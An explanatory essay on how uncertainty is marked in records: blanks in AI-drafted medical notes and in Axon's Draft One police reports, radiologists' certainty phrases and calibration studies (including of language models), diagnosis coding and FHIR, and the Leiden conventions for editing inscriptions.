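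Some scribes, such as Abridge and Amazon's HealthScribe, link passages of the note to the part of the conversation they came from. This is a version of Bryan's audio link that covers the whole note instead of only the blanks. The links let a doctor check a suspicious sentence quickly but don't show which sentences are suspicious. They also help little with omissions, because a symptom the scribe left out has no sentence to click on. Taylor and colleagues mention no flags for doubtful passages in the product they tested, and they did not measure how often doctors went back to the audio.

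In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the scribe's words and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. They may have read the untouched notes and found nothing to change, since they had no complaint about 68 percent of the drafts they assessed. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another. That range suggests that some doctors check much more closely than others, though some may care more about style.

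### Placeholders in police reports

Draft One is a product from Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police departments. It transcribes the camera's audio and has a language model write the narrative part of the officer's report. It does not use the video, so it can include only what someone said aloud. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to describe what they see while recording and, in noisy places, to repeat what people tell them. Repeating an answer prevents some doubtful readings, as saying "five zero milligrams" does.

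Where the audio lacks a necessary detail, the draft contains a bracketed statement that begins with "INSERT". The officer clicks on it and types the missing detail. Axon's system returns an error if an officer tries to submit a report with one of these statements still in it, so they cannot remain in a signed report, whereas the blanks in the hospital notes remained after signing.

The officer does not have to supply the detail, however. Police Magazine reported at the product's launch that, according to Axon, officers must edit each placeholder by either adding information or removing the placeholder. In an invented example, the draft reads "The man drove off in a car [INSERT color and make] heading north." An officer who deletes the brackets leaves "The man drove off in a car heading north." The software accepts this, although AHDI forbids closing up a gap this way. The officer may have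 had a good reason, such as not having seen the car clearly, but a prosecutor who reads the report cannot tell whether the officer didn't know the color or didn't bother to add it.

The placeholder also covers fewer kinds of doubt than a transcriptionist's blank. It appears where the recording has no information, so if the software mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", the draft can contain the wrong number without a placeholder. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation that calls the placeholders a "purported" safeguard, warns that garbled audio can add transcription errors to those the language model makes. Draft One labels recordings with poor sound "File not recommended", but the label applies to the whole file. An officer can check a word by opening the transcript and the footage beside the draft. However, under Axon's default permissions, a newly created user role can generate drafts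 from transcripts but cannot play the recordings until an administrator allows it.

Police departments can switch on further checks. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. An officer who skims will notice these sentences but may still miss a wrong street number. Another setting requires or recommends that the officer change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 percent. Replacing a placeholder with new text counts towards this minimum, but deleting one does not. Cutting or moving other words also counts, so an officer can reach the minimum without adding any facts.

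Axon now also lets departments put some of the questions to officers before Draft One writes the draft. The software analyzes the transcript and lists details that may be missing, and the officer can answer by voice or keyboard or skip the step. An officer who answers at this stage has no draft to be swayed by, which matters because Fraser's listeners so easily came to hear a phrase that had been suggested to them.

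At the end, the officer types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to it. Officers who paste the text into another company's records system can copy up to half the draft in short pieces before the software prompts them to sign.

### Kept drafts and audit trails

Checking whether officers fill in the placeholders or delete them requires comparing the draft with the final report. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found from public records and Axon's manuals that this was impossible because Draft One discarded the draft when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed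 the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. An officer caught in a contradiction could therefore blame the software, and nobody could disprove it. EFF also reported that a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts on at least three occasions.

*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reprints Axon's reply that police have always kept only the final report and not the edits. The comparison is weak because an officer's own draft contains only the officer's words, whereas a program wrote the first version of these reports.

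Even a simple disclosure helps outsiders identify AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclosure at the foot of each AI-drafted report, searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

Some of EFF's criticisms no longer apply. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers a whole department and a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default and saves only that draft, not the officer's edits.

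Axon added it because of new laws. California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). Under the law, a report written with AI must name the program and, according to PolicyRisk, carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The Emerging Technology Observatory notes that the draft does not count as the officer's statement, so an error the officer corrected is not treated as something they said.

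Utah's law is narrower than California's. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer and a certification that the officer checked the report for accuracy, but only California makes departments keep the draft. A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature would also make police publish their AI policies and how they use certain settings, which would let outsiders see whether a department had turned on the optional checks. Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for a law. Those in King County, Washington, refuse all narratives that police wrote with AI. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use.

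A juror cannot tell from either state's disclosure which sentence to doubt, and the same is true of the certificate on a court transcript. California's retained draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer who obtains it can see what the software wrote and what the officer changed.

### Does a blank force a check?

Evidence from hospitals and police software only partly supports the common argument that a blank forces the author to check. The argument contrasts blanks with highlights on doubtful words, which an author can ignore and still have a complete sentence. In the hospitals, however, doctors signed notes with blanks still in them. Axon's software does force the officer to act, but a deletion is enough, and a guess presumably would be too.

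People who can submit a finished draft often do so without editing it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who tested generative AI systems for faults and could have an AI tool write up their findings. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without edits. One said that with the AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Police officers have more reason to be careful than these testers, because they may have to defend their reports in court, but they are also likely to be busier.

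According to the ACLU, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues had 92 senior police officers judge 80 reports, 20 of which had been drafted with Draft One and then reviewed by an officer. The senior officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ratings reflected only how accurate the reports seemed, and overall quality showed no reliable difference. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a different system, reports better results. In that study, 24 experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had used the system, and rated the assisted ones higher on terminology, 4.20 against 3.97 out of 5. Neither study isolated the effect of placeholders.

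The better argument for a blank is that it still warns readers if the author ignores it. If a doctor signs "no foreign ??__?? was identified", the next reader can see that a word is missing. If the transcriptionist had typed a highlighted guess and the highlighting vanished at signing, the next reader would see an ordinary word that might be wrong. Like "(indiscernible)", a blank also avoids suggesting a wording to an author who replays the recording. Draft One loses the first advantage because officers can delete the placeholder without leaving a trace. Axon could restore it by offering officers a third choice, such as "not known", that stays in the report.

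A filled blank can also mislead. Once the doctor has typed a drug name, it looks the same whether they replayed the recording, checked the chart or guessed. Alaska's court transcribers name their source when they add a fact that is not on the recording. A doctor could do the same by adding a note such as "per medication list", which would take a few seconds and show the next reader where the word came from.

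Leaving a blank also works only when the author will review the record and can fill it in. The daughter who left the clinic voicemail will never review its transcript, so if the dose were left blank, the nurse would only know to ring her back.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often officers fill in Draft One's placeholders, delete them or enter something wrong. California's departments should now be accumulating the drafts needed for such a count, but researchers would need the departments' cooperation because, according to EFF, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure.

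## Certainty phrases in radiology reports

When a radiologist writes "probable pneumonia", the doubt is about whether the patient has pneumonia, not about a missing or unclear word in the record. Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans and send a written report to the doctor who ordered the scan, who may never study the images. Small differences in wording can change what that doctor does. In an example from MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* (2025), a doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia could order a CT scan to confirm it, since CT shows the lungs in much more detail than an X-ray. A doctor who reads "likely" might start antibiotics immediately.

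### Why radiologists hedge

Medical images are often ambiguous. A pale patch at the base of a lung may be pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed area of lung, and an X-ray alone may not show which. "Consistent with pneumonia" literally means only that nothing in the image conflicts with pneumonia, so the same patch could also be consistent with the other two. But radiologists tend to use the phrase when they are nearly sure. A doctor who takes it literally will think the radiologist is less certain than they are.

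"Cannot exclude pneumonia" tells the reader very little, because no scan can exclude a disease with certainty. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016), a review of a book by the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, suggests that radiologists write it anyway for legal reasons, since the report is a legal document and stating the truism hands responsibility back to the referring doctor. But *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* notes that radiologists themselves recognize that hedging does not protect them from lawsuits, and it cites earlier work linking ambiguous reports to mismanagement and delayed care.

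Some hedges are easy to miss. *Radiology reporting* lists "no definite", "no obvious", "no evidence of" and "identified" (as in "no fracture identified") among the phrases that make a report less certain. "No fracture identified" allows for a fracture that the radiologist did not see.

### A five-step lexicon

One remedy is to attach a number to each phrase. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a lexicon that they developed in 2009 at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, give its five steps:

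| Phrase | Estimated certainty |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Over 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Under 10% |

Intelligence analysts use similar lists. The New York radiologists include the lexicon in every report, so a doctor or patient can look up what "less likely" means there. *Communication in radiology* (da Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital introduced it gradually over five years and eventually won broad approval, though experienced radiologists were less keen. When da Silva and colleagues proposed a lexicon at their cancer center in São Paulo, 86 percent of the referring doctors called it a great idea, compared with 68 percent of the radiologists.

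Lakhani and colleagues tested whether radiologists already use such words in the same way. They asked 107 radiologists at a teaching hospital to rate 26 phrases on a five-point scale, from 1 (under 10 percent) to 5 (over 90 percent), and 54 replied. "Consistent with" averaged 4.60 and "probably" 3.70, both close to the lexicon. "Unlikely" averaged 1.84, nearer to 25 percent than to the lexicon's "under 10". Opinions varied most on "not excluded". Its average of 1.56 was lower than that of "unlikely", so many radiologists who write "pneumonia not excluded" apparently mean that the patient almost certainly doesn't have it.

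Lakhani and colleagues conclude that radiologists are fairly consistent when they have a scale. They also report that their groups of phrases differed significantly, but this adds little because they had sorted the phrases into groups by score before comparing them.

### How other doctors read the phrases

In 2003, Khorasani and colleagues gave radiologists and referring doctors a list of phrases to rank from most to least certain. The rankings agreed poorly. Agreement was highest for "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". Lakhani and colleagues write that the list had 12 phrases, while da Silva and colleagues and *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology* give 15.

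Ranking can make agreement look worse than it is. Someone who thinks "probably" and "likely" mean the same thing must still put one above the other. If everyone makes that choice at random, the rankings will conflict even though everyone understands the words in the same way. Lakhani and colleagues also point out that ranking as many as 12 terms consistently is difficult.

Da Silva and colleagues used a variation of Khorasani's method with ten phrases, 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was between 0.10 and 0.35, which is poor, but the two groups' average ranks were often close. For example, on a scale where 10 most favors the diagnosis, "compatible" averaged 9.21 among radiologists and 9.24 among referring doctors.

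Radiologists and referring doctors ranked some words in a different order. "Suspicious" had the third-highest average among radiologists but the sixth-highest among referring doctors. Radiologists put it (8.20) well above "possible" (6.93), as the New York lexicon does, but referring doctors put it (7.44) slightly below "possible" (7.79). A radiologist who chose "suspicious" as the stronger warning could therefore have alarmed a surgeon less than by writing "possible". The doctors were probably ranking Portuguese words, so these reversals may not hold in English.

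Other surveys asked what probability each phrase conveys, which avoids the problem with ranking. Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016), in *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, showed primary care doctors and radiologists ten phrases from a hypothetical report about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread). Respondents chose from five probability brackets, ranging from 0–25 percent to 100 percent. Both groups largely agreed on the extremes, putting "diagnostic for" and "represents" at 100 percent and "cannot exclude" and "may represent" at the bottom. Radiologists gave higher probabilities than primary care doctors for five phrases: "diagnostic for", "represents", "suspicious for", "consistent with" and "compatible with". The statistical evidence was strongest for "consistent with" (P < .0001), which is used in a much stronger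 sense than its literal meaning.

Emergency doctors, who work with radiologists all day, seem to read reports more as radiologists do. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) surveyed 42 emergency doctors and 32 radiologists at one hospital about 18 phrases. The groups differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which radiologists again took to mean a higher probability (P = .02). This difference is probably real because Gunn and colleagues had found it too, although chance alone would produce about one such difference in 18 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed moderate differences on other phrases.

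A radiologist can avoid the problem by dropping "compatible with". It literally means the same as "consistent with", and the New York lexicon omits it.

### How patients read them

Patients increasingly read their own reports online, and they interpret some phrases very differently from radiologists. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. They asked patients waiting for scans, and radiologists by email, how likely cancer was given each of ten phrases. They received answers from 115 of the 138 patients they approached and from 59 radiologists. The two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten phrases. The table shows the median answer for seven of them.

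| Wording | Patients | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Probably metastatic disease | 100% | 76–99% |
| Diagnostic for metastatic disease | 76–99% | 100% |
| Represent metastatic disease | 76–99% | 100% |
| Consistent with metastatic disease | 51–75% | 76–99% |
| Compatible with metastatic disease | 51–75% | 76–99% |
| Suspicious for metastatic disease | 26–50% | 51–75% |
| Metastatic disease cannot be excluded | 26–50% | 26–50% |

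On average, patients rated "probably represents cancer" at 4.16 on a scale where 5 stood for 100 percent, and "diagnostic for cancer" at 3.33, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Patients' Interpretations of Radiology Reports* (2016). A radiologist who writes "diagnostic for cancer" means the scan confirms cancer, but a patient may not know the phrase and could think it means the scan was a test for cancer.

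The result for "probably" is harder to explain. "Probably" and "likely" mean nearly the same in everyday English, but at least half the patients must have chosen 100 percent for "probably", while their median for "likely represent" was only 51–75 percent. Something about the questionnaire, such as the order of the questions, may have affected the answers. The survey shows fairly convincingly that patients underestimate the certainty conveyed by "diagnostic for" and "consistent with", but a second survey would be needed to establish that they treat "probably" as certain.

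All these surveys tested phrases in isolation. In practice, a reader also knows the patient's age and symptoms, and usually has the radiologist's description of the image. None of the surveys tested whether a misunderstood phrase led anyone to choose a different treatment.

### The phrases radiologists choose

Even when readers agree on what a phrase means, writers can disagree on which phrase to use. *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) reports a survey sent to 239 radiologists at one hospital. The 142 who responded picked their preferred phrase for each of six levels of confidence. The most popular phrase for "100% confident" was "consistent with", chosen by only 45 percent. "Most likely" led for high likelihood with 31 percent, and "may represent" led for intermediate likelihood with 51 percent. Overall agreement was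 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology* searched the conclusions of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports, written at one hospital between July and September 2016, for 16 certainty phrases. At least one appeared in 2,071 reports (37 percent), and the most common were "likely" and "may represent". Only 119 of the 2,071 (6 percent) contained a phrase that the researchers classed as having good agreement between radiologists and referring doctors: "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely". Among individual senior radiologists, that share ranged from 0 to 14 percent.

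The 6 percent figure is not as bad as it looks, partly because all three agreed phrases belong near the ends of the scale. A radiologist who thinks a diagnosis is about 60 percent likely cannot honestly use any of them. The researchers found the agreed phrases more often in CT and MRI reports than in X-ray reports, as one would expect if the more detailed scans leave less doubt. The figure also depends on which phrases count as agreed. The researchers classed "likely" as having variable agreement, based on earlier work such as Khorasani's ranking, but the radiologists in Lakhani's survey rated it fairly consistently.

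### Do the phrases match the disease?

Even a phrase that all readers interpret the same way can mislead them if radiologists use it for the wrong patients. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. One of the researchers classed each report as negative, indeterminate or positive based on the language of its conclusion. The wording separated the patients well, with appendicitis present in 0.8 percent of those with negative reports, 35.5 percent of those with indeterminate reports and 95.2 percent of those with positive reports.

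Two other radiologists then reread the 152 indeterminate reports, without looking at the scans, and tried to infer what the writer had meant. They decided that 33 meant "no appendicitis", including one in which the appendix was of borderline size and the radiologist had written that acute appendicitis "cannot be excluded". The two readers were right about 32 of the 33 patients, so the writers had known more than they stated in their conclusions.

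The figures from Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues give only limited support to their suggestion that clearer wording could prevent unnecessary operations. They cite the 61 percent of patients with indeterminate reports who had surgery, which is 73 of the 119 whose reports were still indeterminate after the rereading. Only 53 of the 119 had appendicitis, so at least 20 had an unnecessary operation. But two careful readers could not find a definite opinion in these reports, so better wording might not have settled them. The 33 patients whose reports were merely vague ended up in the negative group, where surgeons operated on only 16 of 512.

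The study also illustrates how hard it is to agree on what the words mean. The classification counted "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate, although Lakhani's radiologists gave "likely" and "probably" almost identical scores.

### Measuring calibration when the forecast is a phrase

Calibration is harder to check for a radiologist who writes "likely" than for a forecaster who gives numbers, because "likely" covers a range of probabilities that differs from person to person. To account for this, the MIT-led paper *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities.

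Wang and colleagues started with a survey in which 142 radiologists interpreted common phrases, and fitted a beta distribution to the answers for each phrase. The curve for "consistent with" has a tall peak near 100 percent, and the curve for "may represent" has a broad hump around 50 percent. A beta distribution's shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). For "maybe", they give the example Beta(2, 2), which is symmetrical around 50 percent.

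Next, Wang and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 100 bins and spread each report across them according to its curve. With only five equal bins, a "maybe" report would count as about 0.3 of a report in the middle bin, 0.25 in each bin beside it and 0.1 in each end bin. Ordinary methods would put the whole report in the middle bin.

They also needed to know which patients had the disease. They took 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with the scans in each pair no more than 12 hours apart, and treated the CT report as the truth because CT shows more detail. A language model extracted each disease and its certainty phrase from the reports. In a hand-checked sample, it was 97 percent accurate on X-ray reports and 91 percent on CT reports. CT reports contain hedges too, so a hedged CT finding counted as partly present, in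 proportion to how much of the phrase's curve lay above 50 percent.

Finally, they compared the average stated confidence in each bin with the share of its reports in which the disease was present. Suppose a radiologist writes "maybe" in 100 reports and "likely" in another 100, and the disease is present in 50 of the "maybe" reports and 60 of the "likely" reports. Suppose also that the curve for "likely" is Beta(6, 2), with a mean of 75 percent. The bin from 80 to 100 percent then contains the equivalent of about 10 "maybe" reports and 42 "likely" reports. The disease is present in about 5 of the 10 and 25 of the 42, or 58 percent overall, but the average stated confidence in the bin is 88 percent, so the radiologist is overconfident there by 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin, and is zero when calibration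 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues found that radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely". The method could produce some of this pattern. If a radiologist always wrote "maybe" and exactly half of the patients had the disease, the disease rate would be 50 percent in every bin. The radiologist would appear underconfident in the low bins and overconfident in the high ones, with a calibration error of about 0.19, even though their use of "maybe" was perfectly calibrated.

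This objection applies less to differences between diseases. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous conditions such as infection. But doctors are more likely to order a CT scan within hours of an X-ray when the patient is very ill or the X-ray leaves a question open, so the results may not apply to routine X-rays.

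The method also suggests which phrases a radiologist should replace. It calculates how each replacement would change the calibration error, then searches for the set that reduces the error most without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. It recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely" for edema, or fluid in the lungs, and "may" in place of "absent" for atelectasis. (A caption in the paper has "present" instead of "absent", but that change would make an underconfident radiologist sound even less sure.) The changes improved calibration on reports that Wang and colleagues had set aside for testing.

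This advice has the same weakness as the program that labels every dose "70 percent". A radiologist who often writes "may" could be well calibrated and still give the referring doctor little help in deciding whom to treat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and have not yet tested whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it while dictating.

### The same method applied to language models

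Wang and colleagues also asked three language models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence, either as a number or by choosing one of 12 phrases. Newer models have since replaced all three. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models answered about a third correctly. Their calibration errors were 0.42 to 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 to 0.28 with phrases. Replacing phrases as the method recommended reduced the errors to between 0.04 and 0.10. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the errors with phrases were already smaller, at 0.06 to 0.17, and the replacements improved calibration only for Gemini.

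These results depend on who defines the phrases. GPT-4o had supplied both the 12 phrases and their probability curves. When Wang and colleagues instead used phrases and curves from a survey of 123 people, mostly students, calibration was worse for all three models. GPT-4o's error on TruthfulQA, for example, rose from 0.26 to 0.37. People reading an AI answer will apply a human definition of "probably", so the higher figure is closer to what they would experience.

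### When the phrase becomes a code

Hospitals, insurers and researchers often need diagnoses in a form they can count. Software also turns radiology reports into structured data for training AI systems. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes both explicit and implicit uncertainty in these reports. A phrase such as "possible pneumonia" expresses uncertainty explicitly. Uncertainty is implicit when a report does not mention a finding, because the radiologist may have looked and seen nothing or may have left it out. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted most unmentioned findings in their appendicitis reports as absent.

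A billing code can omit doubt that the radiologist stated explicitly. Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, the radiologist reports "probable pneumonia", and the treating doctor adopts that as the diagnosis. American coders follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which has separate sections for outpatients and for other patients. If the patient was admitted to hospital and the diagnosis at discharge is still "probable", "suspected", "likely" or "possible", the coder must record the condition "as if it existed" (quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*), so the hospital's bill shows pneumonia. Knowt's *The ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, a set of study notes, explains that coders report an outpatient's signs and symptoms instead, so a clinic's bill would show a cough and a fever.

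Norwood's *Inpatient vs. outpatient coding differences place provider certainty under the spotlight* gives the reasons for the inpatient rule. A diagnosis at discharge usually reflects days of observation and tests, and coding it helps show what resources the hospital used. This makes sense for payment, because a hospital treats probable pneumonia much as it treats pneumonia. It works less well for counting cases, because the counts will be too high for inpatients and too low for outpatients. A single hospital stay can be coded both ways, because the inpatient rule covers the hospital's bill but not the doctor's, according to RACmonitor.

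The inpatient rule also lists "consistent with" and "compatible with" as uncertain terms. In the New York lexicon, "consistent with" means over 90 percent and "possible" means about 50 percent, but a diagnosis gets the same inpatient code with either phrase. If a doctor in a clinic uses "consistent with" to mean "almost certainly", the coder may record only a symptom, such as a cough.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems, keeps doubt separate from the diagnosis. A FHIR record of a condition can have a field called verification status, with six values: unconfirmed, provisional, differential, confirmed, refuted and entered in error. "Provisional" means a tentative diagnosis, and "differential" means one of several candidates. The doctor in the example could enter pneumonia as provisional and change the status to confirmed or refuted after a CT scan.

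| Record | Entry for "probable pneumonia" | If a CT scan rules it out after the visit or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's inpatient bill | Pneumonia (J18.9) | Normally still pneumonia |
| Outpatient clinic's bill | Cough (R05.9) and fever (R50.9) | No change needed |
| FHIR record | Pneumonia, provisional | Pneumonia, refuted |

Software that reads FHIR records must take the verificationStatus field into account, because the standard classes it as a modifier, meaning it can change how the rest of the record should be read. A program that ignored it would list a refuted pneumonia as a real one. But the field is optional, and if a doctor leaves it blank, nobody can tell from the record whether the diagnosis was firm. It also can't hold a probability. "Possible pneumonia" and "probable pneumonia" would both normally be recorded as "provisional", so a doctor who wants to preserve the difference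 has to put the original phrase in a note.

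## Brackets and dots in editions of inscriptions and archival documents

Editors of damaged inscriptions mark doubt letter by letter, whereas a FHIR record marks it for a whole diagnosis. The editors use a set of brackets and dots called the Leiden Conventions, which scholars of papyri agreed on in 1931 at a congress in Leiden, in the Netherlands. Over the next fifteen years, most editors of Greek and Latin inscriptions adopted them too. These editors need the signs constantly. In *Conventions in Editing*, a guide to applying them, Dow (1969) estimates that the average Greek inscription has lost more than half its letters.

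### One damaged line

Take an invented Roman tombstone, broken on the right. The surviving letters are D M, then IAE, then AE, then VIXSIT ANIS. Three letters have worn away before IAE and four before AE. At the broken edge there is a single slanting stroke followed by a V. An editor might print:

> D(is) M(anibus) [Iul]iae [....]ae vix{s}it an⟨n⟩is X̣V[- - -]

This means roughly "To the spirits of the dead. For Julia ....a. She lived 15 years". The signs work as follows.

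| Sign | In the line | What the editor asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Round brackets | D(is) M(anibus) | The carver abbreviated; I have written the words out |
| Square brackets around letters | [Iul]iae | Letters stood here and have gone; these are my restoration |
| Dots in square brackets | [....]ae | Four letters have gone, and I do not restore them |
| Dashes in square brackets | [- - -] | Text has gone, and I do not know how much |
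| Curly brackets | vix{s}it | The carver cut this letter, but it does not belong |
| Pointed brackets | an⟨n⟩is | The carver left this letter out; I have added it |
| A dot under a letter | X̣ | The traces fit an X but could be something else |

Square brackets are only for letters that have vanished completely. Dow writes that a letter belongs outside them if the editor can make out even one stroke of it. In "[Iul]iae", the three missing letters could just as well be "Ael", for Aelia, so the editor needs other evidence for Julia, such as her father's tombstone. Some editions print "[Iul?]iae" when the evidence is weak, though editors have long disagreed about whether a mere conjecture should appear inside the brackets at all.

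The dashes after the V leave open whether more numerals followed, so the girl may have been older than 15. Under a convention that Dow helped to draft, editors of Bronze Age tablets from Greece write "50 [" with a space when no digits can have followed the number, and "50[" without one when they cannot tell.

Other signs cover rarer cases. Double brackets, ⟦ ⟧, enclose letters that someone chiselled out in antiquity, such as Nero's name in all eight Athenian inscriptions known to Dow that named him. Curly brackets enclose letters that are on the stone but that the modern editor rejects. The abbreviation "vac." marks a space that the carver left empty, much as "(No audible response)" marks a silence in a court transcript. Editors use capitals for letters they can read but can't make sense of. The epigrapher Louis Robert printed ITEON this way in one Greek text, which warned readers that either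 the carver or the modern reader may have made a mistake.

Pointed brackets can have opposite meanings in different editions. For most of the century before 1932, according to Dow, editors of Greek inscriptions put them around letters to be deleted, and since then they have usually put them around letters to be added. The old meaning survives online. In InsAph's *Epigraphic conventions*, the key to an edition of inscriptions from the ancient city of Aphrodisias in Turkey, pointed brackets mark a superfluous letter. In IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an edition of inscriptions from Roman Tripolitania in Libya, they mark a letter the carver omitted. A reader who sees "an⟨n⟩is" in the first edition should conclude that the stone has ANNIS, and in the second that it has ANIS.

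### A letter seen on its own

The dot under the X follows a rule that Dow stated, drawing on a 1955 article by W. K. Pritchett. An editor should dot a letter if its surviving strokes alone don't settle which letter it was, or if it is too dim for anyone to read a stroke with certainty. The rule applies even when the surrounding text makes the letter clear. On the tombstone, the slanting stroke almost certainly belongs to an X, because VV is not a Roman numeral. But the stroke alone could be half of a V, so the X takes a dot.

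Dow's example is ἔδοξεν ("it was resolved"), a standard formula in Athenian decrees. In Greek capitals, omicron is a circle and theta is a circle with a mark in the middle. If the middle of the letter has worn away, the editor must dot the omicron, even though anyone who knows Greek will recognize the word.

Editors dot a damaged letter only when its identity is in doubt. If only the left upright of a pi (Π) survives, the editor dots it, since several letters begin with an upright. If the two strokes that form its upper right corner survive, the editor prints the pi without a dot. Dow argues that dotting every damaged letter would make the dot worthless, because readers could no longer tell a damaged but certain letter from a doubtful one.

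The rule separates what editors see from what they infer. Editors use everything they know to choose which letter to print, including grammar, set phrases and the length of the line, but they decide whether to dot it from the stone alone. In Dow's words, the editor should give "a true impression of the reading of each letter in isolation". A scholar who suspects a different word can then see which letters are clear on the stone and which ones the editor chose. If editors left out the dot wherever the context seemed decisive, that scholar would mistake an inference for a clear letter.

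Brackets and dots matter in names because context seldom settles a doubtful reading. In an inscription from the late fifth century BC, Benjamin Meritt read the end of a name as "-khimenes". A. E. Raubitschek completed it as Erkhimenes, keeping the brackets and the dot. Dow could not find the name elsewhere, then checked a squeeze, a paper impression of the stone. The letter Meritt had taken for a chi was a kappa, and the name was the well-attested Alkimenes. The brackets and dot showed that Erkhimenes was partly guesswork, but it still took a specialist to find out that it was wrong.

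The rule is hard to follow because an epigrapher who knows the formula expects an omicron before looking at the circle, just as Fraser's listeners heard a phrase once they had seen it written down. Dow complains that less scrupulous editors dot too few letters. Some scholars dot too many, putting a dot under any damaged letter, however legible, as Bodard, Lamé and Mylonas (2026) note in *Damaged characters*. When an inscription survives only in an old handwritten copy, some editors have even dotted letters that they substituted for quite different ones in the copy, which gives the reader almost no information.

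Dow argues from editors' experience and cites no test of readers. No published experiment appears to have tested whether students or historians notice the dot under a letter or understand it as Dow intended.

### Why Dow rejected finer grades

Some scholars proposed an extra step between a doubtful letter and a missing one. For the word καί ("and") with a damaged alpha, the editor would print κ[α]ί if nothing was left of the alpha, κ[α̣]ί if there was one small trace, κα̣ί if there was a larger trace, and plain καί if half the letter survived.

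Dow described two objections to this as fatal. First, damage varies almost endlessly, and nobody could define where "one small trace" ends and a larger one begins, so each editor would draw the line differently. Second, readers would naturally take a dot inside square brackets to mean that the restoration was doubtful, when it was supposed to mean that a trace of the letter survived.

A different symbol would answer the second objection. The first is harder to answer, and it explains why Dow's single dot works better than a scale. Whether the strokes could belong to another letter is a yes-or-no question, and two editors who disagree can test it by drawing the rival letters over a photograph. They have no such test for how much of the letter remains. The radiologists who chose different phrases for the same level of confidence had a similar problem with degrees.

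Dow accepted one extra grade for restorations, a small question mark for those that are probable but not certain. Dow thought a double question mark for merely possible ones was an unwise complication, and that the editor should put such suggestions in the commentary, with reasons.

However, a single dot can't distinguish a letter with two candidates from a letter with seven. Listing the candidates solves this without a scale, and digital editions have a way to do it.

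### Storing the doubt as data

EpiDoc (2026) is a set of guidelines, maintained by a loose community of scholars, for encoding ancient texts in the TEI standard. It adopts the distinctions behind the Leiden signs but does not require the signs themselves. The encoder records that an editor restored three letters, and a separate program, called a stylesheet, decides how to print that. Parts of the tombstone would look like this:

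```
<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">Iul</supplied>iae
<gap reason="lost" quantity="4" unit="character"/>ae
<unclear>X</unclear>V<gap reason="lost" extent="unknown" unit="character"/>
```

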